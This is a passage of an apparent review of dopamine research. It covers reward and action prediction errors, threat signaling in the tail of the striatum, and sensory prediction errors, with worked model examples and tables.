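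Berke argues that the evidence does not fit the common view that brief bursts of dopamine drive learning while its slowly changing background level sets motivation. Dopamine in a rat's nucleus accumbens rises within seconds as the rat works towards a reward, closely following the value of each moment. Stimulating dopamine neurons can also make a rat more likely to start a task within a few hundred milliseconds, which is much too fast for a slow background signal.

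In Berke's account, the brain separates the two messages inside the striatum. Nearby acetylcholine neurons can make dopamine axons release dopamine even when the cell bodies in the midbrain do not fire. Release could therefore follow value and motivate the animal, while midbrain firing carries the reward prediction error (RPE). The acetylcholine neurons also pause for about 150 milliseconds after an unexpected cue. Acetylcholine normally holds back synaptic changes, so dopamine arriving during the pause could cause learning, while dopamine arriving at other times could affect current behaviour. Berke calls this switch speculative and incomplete.

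Dopamine release may appear to differ from firing partly because researchers have compared the cell bodies of one neuron subtype with the axons of another. When Azcorra and colleagues recorded cell bodies and axons at the same time without separating the subtypes, the two signals had an average correlation of 0.37. Within a single subtype, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.67, so local control of release could still explain some of the difference.

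Berke also proposes that dopamine has the same role throughout the striatum, signaling whether a limited resource is worth spending. The resource is energy in the part of the dorsal striatum concerned with movement, attention in the part concerned with cognition, and time in the nucleus accumbens. A dopamine signal that moving is worthwhile would rise with movement without encoding any particular movement. On this view, regional differences in dopamine reflect several value estimates and do not require a separate reward for each region.

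Long and Masmanidis (2025) reply in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* that brief dopamine signals mainly drive learning and have only a small effect on immediate movement. Much of their argument concerns the strength of artificial stimulation. Howe and Dombeck had made resting mice start to run by stimulating dopamine axons in the dorsal striatum, although the effect varied considerably between sessions. In 2018 Coddington and Dudman measured how strongly their stimulation activated dopamine axons and compared it with the response to a natural reward. Stimulating the substantia nigra made mice move only when the response was about five times the natural one. Stimulation at the natural level still taught mice to prefer a place.

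In another experiment, Long, Masmanidis and colleagues inhibited dopamine neurons at two moments in a task where mice had learned to lick after a cue in anticipation of a reward. Inhibition just after the reward greatly reduced this licking on later trials, as expected if dopamine maintains the learned association. Inhibition before the reward, when the mice were starting to lick, had a modest effect in the substantia nigra and no detectable effect in the VTA. Inhibiting part of the motor cortex gave the opposite pattern. The researchers also recorded striatal neurons and found strong, rapid changes in firing only when stimulation released more than about three to four times as much dopamine as a natural reward.

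If the hypothesis is right, the movement problems of Parkinson's disease come mostly from lasting changes at synapses. A long shortage of dopamine might act like a constant negative prediction error, slowly lowering the value of every action. Berke also raises this possibility. Long and Masmanidis cite a recent experiment in which mice kept their motor function after researchers eliminated rapid dopamine fluctuations.

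They acknowledge that overstimulation cannot explain why inhibiting dopamine neurons sometimes changes movement. An unexpected drop of water may also be a poor guide to the largest natural dopamine signal, since a strong threat might cause a larger one. And most experiments stimulated many kinds of dopamine neuron together, which could have masked a subtype that controls movement. They recommend manipulating a candidate group of "movement cells" and measuring the effects on both movement and learning, a direct comparison that nobody had yet made.

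People's movements seem to respond quickly to prediction errors. Korbisch and Ahmed (2026), in *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, had volunteers reach towards targets that gave rewards with known probabilities and then bring their hand back. The return movement was relatively faster after a better-than-expected result and slower after a worse one. The difference was visible 212 milliseconds after the feedback. This timing is consistent with a fast effect of dopamine, but the study did not measure dopamine, and another signal might have changed the speed.

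### Learning from actions chosen elsewhere

*Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2022) examines how movement-related dopamine could act as a teaching signal. It starts from a weakness of the actor–critic model, which assumes that the actor in the basal ganglia chose the action that led to the reward. The motor cortex and the cerebellum also control movement, so the basal ganglia often have to learn from an action they did not choose.

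Suppose the possible actions are reaches of different lengths. The basal ganglia favour a reach of 0, which would earn nothing, but the motor cortex keeps making a reach of 1, which always earns a reward of 1. The critic's prediction soon rises to 1. From then on the RPE is 1 − 1 = 0, and the actor gets no signal to change its preference for a reach of 0.

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's solution is to give each action its own predicted value. The prediction is highest for the action that the basal ganglia favour, μ, and falls with the squared distance of the actual action, a, from it:

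Q(a) = V(now) − (a − μ)²/σ²

The constant σ sets how steeply the prediction falls. Comparing what happened with the prediction for the action taken gives a new error:

δ⁺ = r + γV(next) − V(now) + (a − μ)²/σ²

The first three terms are the ordinary RPE. The last is the action surprise, which grows as the action differs more from what the basal ganglia would have done. The critic updates its value in proportion to δ⁺, and the actor shifts its favoured action in proportion to δ⁺(a − μ).

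In the reaching example, let V(now) = 1 and σ = 1, and assume nothing follows the reach. The model predicts that a reach of 1 will be worth 1 − 1² = 0. When the reach earns 1, δ⁺ is +1 and the actor's preference moves towards the longer reach. If the reach had earned nothing, the RPE would have been −1, the surprise +1 and δ⁺ = 0, so the preference would not have moved. The circuit therefore moves towards a surprising action only when that action turns out better than its distance from the favoured action had suggested.

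To do this, the striatum needs a copy of the command that the body actually carried out. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar point to known pathways from the motor cortex, thalamus and cerebellum that could supply it. They simulated an agent moving to a target and a two-jointed arm reaching for one. When a second controller made half the choices, the network with action surprise learned faster and performed better than networks trained on the RPE alone. When the second controller made all the choices, the RPE-only networks learned nothing.

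The model predicts that movement-related dopamine should fade with practice, as the basal ganglia come to favour the actions that other regions choose. The model has one reward and one value function, and its error is the sum of two terms. Different neurons could carry the two terms, as long as they release dopamine in the same area. A stronger surprise term in the dorsal striatum would push the actor to imitate other regions more directly, which might explain why movement signals are more common there.

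### The action prediction error

In a second model, the signal is an action prediction error (APE), which does not include reward. APE is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action in that situation. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig used APE in a 2019 model of habits, in which an animal comes to repeat an action simply because it has often done so before.

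Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, modelled the two kinds of error side by side. For a choice with an immediate outcome, the updates are:

RPE = r − V, then V ← V + α × RPE

APE = a − A, then A ← A + ε × APE

Here a is 1 for the action taken, A is the strength of the link between the situation and that action, and α and ε are learning rates. Suppose a mouse hears a high tone and goes left on four trials in a row. Both learning rates are 0.5, both estimates start at 0, and the reward stops after the second trial.

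| Trial | Reward | RPE | V afterwards | APE | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.1875 | +0.125 | 0.9375 |

While the reward continues, the two errors look identical. Once the reward stops, the value falls but the link from high tone to left keeps strengthening. Action surprise would behave differently, because the missing reward would count against the action.

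### Tones, turns and the tail of the striatum

Greenstreet and colleagues looked for this signal in the tail of the striatum. A thirsty mouse put its nose into a central port and heard half a second of short, overlapping tones. One side port gave 2 microlitres of water if most of the tones were low (5 to 10 kilohertz), and the other did if most were high (20 to 40 kilohertz). Destroying the tail before training made mice learn more slowly and reach lower accuracy (11 mice, against 10 controls). Removing only its dopamine supply had a similar effect (9 mice, against 5 controls) and did not slow the mice's movements.

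The researchers used photometry to measure dopamine release in the tail of the striatum in ten mice and in the ventral striatum in seven. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose after rewards and dipped when they failed to come. In the tail, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Leaving out the tones made no significant difference to this response, and playing them while the mouse moved around an open box produced no response. These checks matter because *Dopamine axons in dorsal striatum encode contralateral visual stimuli and choices* (Moss, Zatka-Haas and colleagues, 2021) reports responses to images on the opposite side in another part of the striatum, even when mice had to keep still.

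The tail signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the decline. A pure movement signal should stay the same if the movement does. The tail signal was also smaller, on average, when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial.

The researchers then replaced one familiar sound with white noise while still requiring the same turn. In the six mice tested, the tail signal during the turn grew again. An APE should grow in this case, because the new sound doesn't yet predict the turn. In the ventral striatum, the response to the cue shrank because the new sound predicted less reward. White noise had no significant effect on the tail signal when the mice heard it in an open box, so its novelty alone does not explain the result.

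Changing the reward size had no significant effect on dopamine in the tail of the striatum, but it did alter dopamine in the ventral striatum. This was true both when the port gave three times the usual amount of water or none on random trials, and when one port always gave three times as much as the other in other sessions.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the finding that dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum don't respond to reward. First, Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice meant for tail recordings because their signals responded to reward. They later examined six of the brains and found that the fibre had missed the tail in all six, but its location in the other two mice remains unconfirmed. Second, Azcorra and colleagues saw responses to water in Vglut2 axons, which project most densely to the rear of the striatum. Sound may explain part of the disagreement,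 because neurons in the tail can respond to the click of a water valve, and Greenstreet and colleagues muffled theirs.

To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain. They did this while the mouse was at the central port, on trials where the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards the side opposite the stimulation. This happened in ten mice at a lower light power and seven at a higher one. The stimulation did not change the choice on the same trial, so it seems to have affected learning. The same procedure in the ventral striatum had no significant effect in eight mice at the lower power or five at the higher.

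Timing also mattered, since stimulating the tail of the striatum when the mouse reached a side port, where it would learn the outcome, had no significant effect (ten mice at the lower power, six at the higher). Stimulation also did not make mice prefer or avoid a place, start moving, or move differently. These results support Long and Masmanidis in a pathway where the natural signal follows movement, and where a direct effect on movement might therefore have seemed most likely. They do not settle the question for the Anxa1 neurons in other parts of the striatum.

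Natural variation in the signal supported the same conclusion. After a larger tail response, mice were more likely to repeat their choice (four mice) and took a more similar path on the next trial (six mice).

A mouse cannot learn this task from an APE alone. At first it goes left about half the time after a high tone and right the other half, and the APE strengthens whichever action it takes, whether or not that action earns water. In the simulations, an agent with only an APE stayed at chance, while an agent with only an RPE learned the task. An agent with both learned faster than the RPE-only agent, but only after the RPE had made it favour the correct side, because the APE was then strengthening mostly correct choices.

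The combined model added the outputs of the two systems, plus some noise, and chose the action with the highest total. When the researchers let the reward-trained actor's weights fade as the RPE shrank, control gradually passed to the system trained by the APE. Mice showed a similar shift. Inhibiting the tail's output neurons had no significant effect early in training, but consistently altered choices once the mice were correct more than about 65 per cent of the time. In expert mice, silencing the tail impaired performance, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not.

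In this model, the brain has two error signals but only one reward, and the resulting habit depends on value only indirectly. The mouse first repeats an action because it earns water, and the tail of the striatum then stores the repeated action. This could make a reliable habit quick to use and resistant to a few bad outcomes, but it would also make the mouse slow to adapt when the rewards change.

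Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's model fits the tail of the striatum less well, because it requires the reward prediction error (RPE) and the action surprise to reach the same tissue, and the tail signal showed no sign of an RPE. The model could still apply to parts of the striatum that receive both reward and movement signals. The action prediction error (APE) does not explain all dopamine activity in the tail, since Greenstreet and colleagues also saw dopamine responses to threats there in the same mice.

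## Dopamine signals for threat and novelty, 2017–2026

Before Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the tail of the striatum, Naoshige Uchida, Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida and their colleagues at Harvard University had argued that dopamine in this region is mainly a signal about threat. They first singled out the tail because of its wiring. Using a modified rabies virus that spreads backwards from a neuron to the cells that send it input, they compared the inputs to eight groups of dopamine neurons with different targets. The ventral striatum was a major source of input to seven of the groups but sent little to the eighth, the neurons that project to the tail. Those neurons received relatively more input from areas such as the subthalamic nucleus, according to the review by Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2018), *Multiple Dopamine Systems*.

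### New, loud and sudden events

Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, used photometry to record calcium in dopamine axons while head-fixed mice learned what various odours predicted. Axons in the ventral striatum did not respond to a new odour until the researchers had paired it with a reward. Axons in the tail of the striatum responded strongly the first time a mouse smelled a new odour. This response faded over tens of trials, by an amount that depended on what the odour predicted.

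The 2017 recordings also showed a response to water in the tail. It shrank in later experiments when the researchers played a sound that masked the noise of the water delivery, so the mice had probably been responding largely to the noise. With that corrected, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, found that the two regions responded very differently to the same events:

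| Event | Dopamine axons in the ventral striatum | Dopamine axons in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Rise, larger for more water | Little response, whatever the amount |
| Expected water fails to arrive | Fall | No response |
| Bitter taste | Fall | No response |
| Air puff | Fall | Rise, larger for a stronger puff |
| Neutral tone | Little response | Rise, larger for a louder tone |

The responses in the tail don't fit a single scale from bad to good, because a bitter taste and an air puff are both unpleasant and only the puff had an effect. They don't fit motivational salience either, since a large drink matters a great deal to a thirsty mouse. In a commentary, Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018), *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, point out that the researchers might have concluded that these axons ignore unpleasant events if they had tested only the bitter taste, or that the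 axons signal unpleasantness in general if they had tested only the puff.

### Learning to stay away

Menegas and colleagues then tested what the signal does. Mice chose between a left and a right port for water, and the researchers stimulated dopamine axons whenever a mouse collected water on one side. Mice chose that side more often when the stimulation was in the ventral striatum and less often when it was in the tail of the striatum, even though they still got water there. Because the stimulation came after each choice, its effect on later choices looks like learning.

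Destroying the dopamine neurons that project to the tail had a similarly specific effect. Normal mice avoid a port that delivers an air puff, a bitter taste or less water than the other port. Mice without these neurons still learned to avoid the bitter taste and the smaller reward, but they stopped avoiding the puff. They did avoid it initially, which suggests that other circuits handle the immediate reaction.

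A similar pattern appeared when mice met a new object. Normal mice kept approaching it and quickly retreating, often for more than ten minutes. Mice without dopamine input to the tail of the striatum began the same way but soon lingered beside the object, although they approached it as often as before. In normal mice, these dopamine neurons became active when the animal was close to the object, not when it set out toward it. Stimulating them made mice retreat quickly from a familiar object too, and the short visits continued after the stimulation stopped.

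Watabe-Uchida and Uchida conclude that dopamine drives learning along at least two axes, one for the value of outcomes and one for external threats. On their account, the tail receives a threat prediction error, a signal of whether something was more threatening than predicted. A bitter drink and an air puff would both rank low on value, but the drink would rank near zero on threat and the air puff would rank high. Siciliano and colleagues suggest that the difference is the potential for bodily harm. A rush of air or a loud noise could mean that a predator is close, whereas a bad taste calls for a change of plan but not an immediate escape.

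Unlike an ordinary TD error, the tail signal responds to new stimuli before the animal has learned anything about them, and it does not dip when an expected air puff fails to arrive. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida see both differences as sensible for learning about danger. An animal that assumes new things may be dangerous is less likely to be killed by one, and an animal that does not quickly unlearn a threat is safer if the threat returns. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a missing dip would usually be evidence against a prediction error. The theory has independent support from Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024), who reported at a conference that dopamine neurons projecting to the tail encode an aversive prediction error while animals learn to fear a cue, and that this learning requires those neurons.

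### Why some mice stay cautious

Animals are ambivalent about novelty, which reinforcement-learning researchers have often treated as a bonus that makes an agent explore. *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022) describes how 26 mice responded to a new object in a large arena they had grown used to. The researchers tracked each animal's nose and tail for four days. In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object nose first with its tail held well back, a posture the researchers interpret as risk assessment. Some mice later began to expose their tails and engage with the object, while others never did. These differences were stable. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second.

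To separate novelty from surprise, the researchers gave nine other mice a familiar object that they did not expect to find in the arena. These mice also approached cautiously at first but soon engaged with the object. Surprise therefore seems enough to trigger risk assessment, while unfamiliarity with the object delays engagement.

Mice without the tail's dopamine input still assessed the object at first, but more of them than controls then engaged with it (17 mice per group). Analysis with an algorithm that divides behaviour into short, recurring movements showed that removing the dopamine made both cautious approaches and the cautious retreats that usually followed them less common. If dopamine only strengthened retreat, the approach should have stayed the same. The mouse may instead have chosen the whole sequence before setting out, based on how dangerous it already judged the object to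 be.

Akiti and colleagues explain these results with a model in which novelty sets an initial threat prediction and dopamine then updates it. The model uses the object's physical salience as a proxy for danger, because the mouse cannot safely wait for evidence of real harm. As a made-up example, suppose two mice start with a threat prediction of 0.3, avoid anything above 0.5 and have a learning rate of 0.5. At close range the object registers as 0.9 for one mouse and 0.1 for the other. The first mouse's error is +0.6, so its prediction rises to 0.6 and it starts to stay away. The second mouse's error is −0.2, so its prediction falls to 0.2 and it engages. Consistent with the model, the size of a mouse's dopamine response to the object, measured in the tail of the striatum, predicted how it behaved.

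### The monster experiment

In these experiments the mice had little to gain by approaching the object. Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, studied what happens when mice have more to gain. They first mapped where the threat-like signal occurs. In 66 head-fixed mice, each with a fibre at a different site in the striatum, they measured dopamine release in response to three amounts of water (1, 3 and 10 microlitres) and three loudnesses of tone (50, 75 and 100 decibels). Water raised dopamine across much of the striatum. Louder tones reduced dopamine towards the front and increased it only in the tail, at the back. Where dopamine rose more steeply with loudness, it tended to rise less steeply with the amount of water (a correlation of −0.53).

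In the main experiment, a thirsty mouse left a small shelter and walked 40 centimetres along a box to a water spout. In some sessions, a dinosaur mask 18 centimetres high, which the researchers called a monster, stood at the far end. When the mouse came within 10 centimetres of the spout, the monster lunged forward with a 120-decibel roar. It kept lunging, without ever touching the mouse, until the mouse went back to the shelter.

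All 24 mice in the behavioural test triggered the monster on the first trial, and most fled without drinking. Over the rest of that session, they increasingly turned back before triggering it. On later days they got to the water more often but still hurried back to the shelter after triggering the monster, so they had apparently learned to tolerate the threat without forgetting it.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster lunged (19 mice), and a large monster caused a bigger response than a small one (three mice each). Mice with larger responses avoided the monster more often (correlation 0.69). Photometry signals are hard to compare between animals, but the response was also larger on trials when a mouse fled than on trials when the same mouse drank.

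After losing the dopamine input to the tail, six mice avoided the monster less than six controls did and collected water even on their first encounter with it. They performed normally when there was no monster. They still ran back to the shelter quickly after it lunged, so they had evidently noticed it. Across 18 mice, the further back in the striatum the damage lay, the less the mice avoided the monster. By contrast, infusing the tail with a drug that keeps released dopamine active for longer made mice avoid even the small monster.

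The effect appeared on the first encounter, before the mice had any experience of the monster to learn from, so it bears on Long and Masmanidis's argument that brief dopamine signals mainly drive learning. But the ablation was done more than a week earlier, and long-term changes at synapses might have made the mice bolder in the meantime. A second experiment makes that less likely. Shortly before the session, the researchers infused ablated mice with a drug that activates either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors, and avoidance returned on the first trial. Such drugs act for much longer than a natural burst of dopamine, so the result doesn't show that a single burst is enough.

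### Opposite roles for D1 and D2 neurons

The monster excited both main types of neuron in the tail of the striatum, but their activity predicted opposite choices. Mice whose D1 neurons responded more strongly to the lunge avoided the monster more (a correlation of 0.74), and mice whose D2 neurons were more active just before the lunge avoided it less (−0.62). When Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues destroyed the tail's D1 neurons, mice avoided the monster less from the first day. When they destroyed the D2 neurons, the mice behaved like controls on the first day but did not become bolder over the next two sessions.

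D1 neurons in the tail of the striatum seem to promote avoidance and D2 neurons to suppress it, much as the standard account says they do for other behaviour. This would explain why more dopamine can make a mouse approach a port if released in the ventral striatum but avoid the port if released in the tail. The error signal could have the same form in both regions but opposite effects because the downstream circuits differ.

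The researchers also stimulated dopamine axons in the tail, within the natural range, while head-fixed mice saw a light and heard a recorded howl. The stimulation immediately strengthened the D1 neurons' response to the light and sound, and prevented the decline that control mice showed in the next session. It had no detectable effect on D2 neurons. Stimulation without a light or sound did not excite the D1 neurons, so dopamine seems to amplify a sensory response rather than trigger avoidance by itself.

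### Getting used to a threat

As mice got used to the monster, its effect on dopamine in the tail of the striatum weakened. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that the lunge became more predictable, which would shrink a prediction error, or that the mice learned the monster was harmless. Both probably happened, but the recordings cannot separate their effects.

Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes how Tsuruga and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decline matters. Mice smelled one odour before water, another before an air puff and a third before nothing. At first they blinked in anticipation of the puff. Over time they blinked less and began to lick in anticipation of the water, while the dopamine response to the puff declined. When the researchers used optogenetics to prevent this decline, the mice took longer to get used to the puff and were worse at seeking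 the reward. *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, an earlier version of the study, calls the effect on reward learning indirect. A mouse still preoccupied with the puff may learn less about the water.

### Threat avoidance without the tail

Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, used a monster task to test whether the ventral striatum handles reward and the tail handles threat, as the two axes might suggest. Destroying the dopamine neurons that project to the ventral striatum impaired the pursuit of distant rewards, as expected, but it also impaired threat avoidance, much as destroying the tail's dopamine input did.

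Simultaneous recordings from both regions suggest why. Ventral dopamine tracked the mouse's speed towards its current goal, which was either the water or the shelter. A TD error would do the same if places closer to the goal had higher value. Dopamine in the tail instead reflected how close the monster was and which way the mouse was facing relative to it. A mouse escaping danger needs to know where both safety and the threat are, so losing either signal could make it worse at avoidance. The ablation therefore doesn't clearly separate the two regions' roles in behaviour, but their signals still look different.

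Aversive and novel events also affect dopamine in parts of the ventral striatum. The review *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* describes axons in the ventral nucleus accumbens that respond to unpleasant events and the cues that predict them. These axons also respond to rewards, so they may signal motivational salience. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli over Extended Temporal Windows* reports that novelty raises dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens and changes dopamine responses to familiar stimuli. Novelty signals therefore also occur outside the tail of the striatum, contrary to what the 2017 recordings had suggested.

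### Threat or action?

Action prediction error (APE) is a rival explanation for much of this evidence. On this account, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rises when a mouse makes a turn that its brain did not predict. A mouse fleeing from a monster also turns, and the turn becomes more predictable with practice. Under both accounts, the signal should therefore be larger on trials when the mouse flees and should fade over days, so recordings from freely moving mice are weak evidence for either account.

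Responses to sound should be more informative, but here the laboratories disagree. Greenstreet and colleagues found no significant response to sounds in the tail, whereas the Harvard group found one that grew with loudness. Furuyama, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum*, side with Harvard. They too held the mice's heads still, and found that bursts of noise raised dopamine in the tail. The two original experiments differed in several ways:

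| | Greenstreet and colleagues | Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mice during the sound tests | Free to move | Heads held still |
| Sounds | Half-second tone mixtures or white noise | One-second pure tones |
| Loudness | 60–80 decibels | 50, 75 and 100 decibels |
| Source of the sound | Central speaker | Side opposite the recorded half of the brain |
| Target behind the reference point on the skull | 1.8 mm | 1.7 mm |
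| Target to the side of the midline | 3.45–3.55 mm | 3.2 mm |

Loudness is the most obvious explanation. Furuyama and colleagues found that mice avoided a compartment where they heard noise at 85 decibels, with their time there falling from about 56 to 31 per cent. Their pupils widened at 105 decibels but not at 45. Greenstreet and colleagues' sounds may have been too quiet to seem threatening. However, the middle tone in the Harvard map, at 75 decibels, was within the range of Greenstreet and colleagues' sounds, so loudness may not be the full explanation.

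Familiarity could also have contributed. Greenstreet and colleagues played sounds outside the task at the end of a session, about once every five seconds for ten minutes, so any response to novelty might have faded quickly. They also played quiet white noise in the training box constantly to hide the clicks of the water valves. The white noise they used as a new cue was louder and clearly audible, but it may not have seemed very new.

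Differences in recording site probably matter less. The nominal positions are similar, and Greenstreet and colleagues also found reward responses just in front of the tail, as expected from the Harvard map. Their fibres were nominally about a millimetre deeper, but the laboratories may have measured depth from different surfaces. A small difference could still matter if different kinds of dopamine axon cluster in different parts of the tail.

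In the Harvard tone test, part of the response to loudness could reflect an unpredicted attempt to move. The tones came from the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and turning towards that side raises dopamine in Greenstreet and colleagues' data. A head-fixed mouse cannot turn towards a noise, but it can try, and it may try harder when the noise is louder.

The stimulation experiments conflict more directly, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. Menegas and colleagues made mice avoid a port by stimulating the tail's dopamine axons when the mice collected water there. Greenstreet and colleagues' stimulation had no such effect, even at a higher power than they needed to influence choices. However, *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons for auditory threat memories* cites an experiment in which inhibiting these axons reduced fear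 responses to sounds.

Both signals may well exist. Greenstreet and colleagues showed mice with APE-like signals dark, rapidly expanding discs, which resemble an approaching predator, and saw threat responses in the same region. They suggest that two genetic subtypes of dopamine neuron project to the tail, with Vglut2 neurons carrying the threat error and Anxa1 neurons the APE. This proposal fits Azcorra and colleagues' treadmill recordings, in which air puffs excited Vglut2 axons and acceleration excited Anxa1 axons. A fibre that collects light from both subtypes would record whichever signal the task produced.

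To decide, an experimenter would have to record the two subtypes separately and vary threat and movement independently. For example, the threat and the only exit could each be on the left or the right, so that a mouse sometimes had to turn towards the threat to escape. On other trials, harmless sounds could cue the same turns. A threat signal should depend on how dangerous the event seems, even when the mouse keeps still, and not on which way the mouse turns. An APE should appear only with turns away from the recorded side of the brain, and should shrink as those turns become predictable, however loud the threat. If each subtype showed one of these patterns, stimulating them separately at the moment of choice and at the outcome could show whether one teaches avoidance and the other repetition.

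### Negative reward, second reward or attention

If the threat account is at least partly right, it is still unclear what quantity the signal represents. It acts like a negative reward in that the Harvard mice avoided a port that triggered it. But a general negative reward should also include bitter tastes and missing water, so the tail signal is at most one component, which the brain might add to others elsewhere.

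It fits the evidence better to call it a second reward, meaning a separate quantity that the animal learns to minimise. Threat seems to have its own predictions and error, and the ablations removed learning about air puffs but not about water. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida point out that separate systems can have different learning rates and starting assumptions. Storing reward and threat separately also preserves information. Suppose one place offers water worth 5 and a threat of 4, and another offers water worth 1 and no threat. Both have a net value of 1. If the mouse becomes thirstier and water counts double, the first place is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the second 2. A mouse that had stored only the net values could not tell which place was now better, and would have to learn about them again.

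A third possibility, which Menegas suggested after the 2017 recordings, is that dopamine in the posterior striatum might guide attention instead of value. This is plausible because the tail receives input from the auditory and visual cortices and can influence sensory areas in return. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also cite experiments in which activating or inhibiting the tail changed how well animals told sounds apart. Attention alone does not easily explain why stimulation drove mice away from a port that gave them water, unless the mice were attending to something they already found threatening. The mice that lost their dopamine input had also clearly noticed the monster, since they ran from it as fast as ever. The signal could still both draw attention to a threatening sight and help the animal recognise it later.

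A mouse facing both the monster and the water has to either avoid the monster or approach the water. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues describe three ways it might decide. The brain could convert threat into value and compare options on a single scale, or it could keep the two separate and change their weights with the situation. The tail could also veto the pursuit of reward, using a fast route to brainstem areas that trigger escape while other regions are still evaluating the options. Green and colleagues' recordings give some support to conversion, because ventral dopamine signaled the shelter as a goal much as it did the water. The shelter has no water in it, so its value must have come at least partly from the danger outside.

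## Salience, neutral events and rival theories of dopamine, 2017–2026

Loud noises and lunging monsters matter to a mouse, so a dopamine response to them might reflect how good or bad they are. A value-based theory would have more trouble explaining a response to a surprise that leaves the animal no better or worse off than it expected. If dopamine neurons respond to such surprises, they may carry sensory prediction errors, which concern what happens rather than how good it is.

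### A new flavour of equal value

In 2017, Takahashi and colleagues changed the flavour of a rat's reward without changing its value. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024). Rats smelled an odour and then went to one of two wells for one or three drops of chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally. Occasionally the researchers changed either the number of drops or the flavour. Dopamine neurons in the VTA fired more for an unexpected extra drop and less when an expected drop was missing, as an RPE should. The same neurons also fired more when only the flavour changed, and this response faded as the rats got used to the new flavour.

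After damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, dopamine neurons on the damaged side no longer reacted to changes in either the flavour or the number of drops. After damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, they kept firing strongly to the new flavour for the whole block of trials, as though it never became familiar. They still reacted to an extra drop, and that response still declined with experience. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to help predict which reward is coming more than how much it is worth.

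A rise in firing signals to the rest of the brain that something was unexpected, but not what it was. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, looked for the missing information in groups of neurons. Their rats drank grape and tropical punch Kool-Aid, again with no preference between them. The researchers pooled recordings of 30 probable dopamine neurons from seven rats. Individual neurons increased their firing by similar amounts when the drink was switched in either direction. This also makes a hidden preference an unlikely explanation, because if a rat had preferred grape, one switch should have raised firing and the other lowered it.

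Stalnaker and colleagues then trained a decoder, a pattern-recognition program, on the activity of all 30 neurons. On trials not used in its training, it could identify the new flavour as early as 175 milliseconds after the drink arrived. This worked only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only early in each block. By the last ten trials, accuracy had fallen to chance although the rats were still tasting the same flavour, so the neurons' activity did not simply reflect taste.

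The researchers found a similar pattern in brain scans of 23 people who had learned to expect sweet or savoury food odours. When one odour unexpectedly replaced the other, a decoder identified the new odour from midbrain activity about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On later trials it did no better than chance. A midbrain scan doesn't isolate dopamine neurons, and 30 neurons is a small sample, so the evidence for a code spread across the population is still thin. Neither experiment tested whether other brain areas use such a code. The simpler finding, that dopamine neurons react to a change of flavour, is better supported because it has appeared in several groups of rats.

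### A vector of sensory errors

Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed a model in 2018 in which dopamine reports errors about sensory features as well as reward. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, it builds on the successor representation, a table of forecasts about which states the agent will visit. For a present state s and a possible future state x, the entry M(s, x) is the expected number of future visits to x, with later visits counting for less:

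M(s, x) = P(x one step ahead) + γP(x two steps ahead) + γ²P(x three steps ahead) + …

Here P is the probability of being in x at that step under the agent's policy. The agent can then work out the value of s by multiplying each forecast by the reward R(x) available in that state and adding up the results:

V(s) = Σ R(x)M(s, x)

The agent can learn these forecasts with TD learning. The ordinary scalar error and the vector of errors have the same form:

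| What the agent learns | Error |
|---|---|
| Value | δ = r + γV(next) − V(now) |
| Visits to each state x | δ(x) = 1[next is x] + γM(next, x) − M(now, x) |

The term 1[next is x] equals 1 if the agent has just arrived in x and 0 otherwise. Gardner and colleagues used successor features, a version that predicts features such as a taste or a sound instead of whole states.

Suppose an odour has always led to chocolate milk and the experimenter switches to vanilla. Both flavours are worth 1, nothing follows the milk, and the learning rate is 0.5.

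| Trial after the switch | Forecast of chocolate | Forecast of vanilla | Predicted value | Error for chocolate | Error for vanilla | RPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

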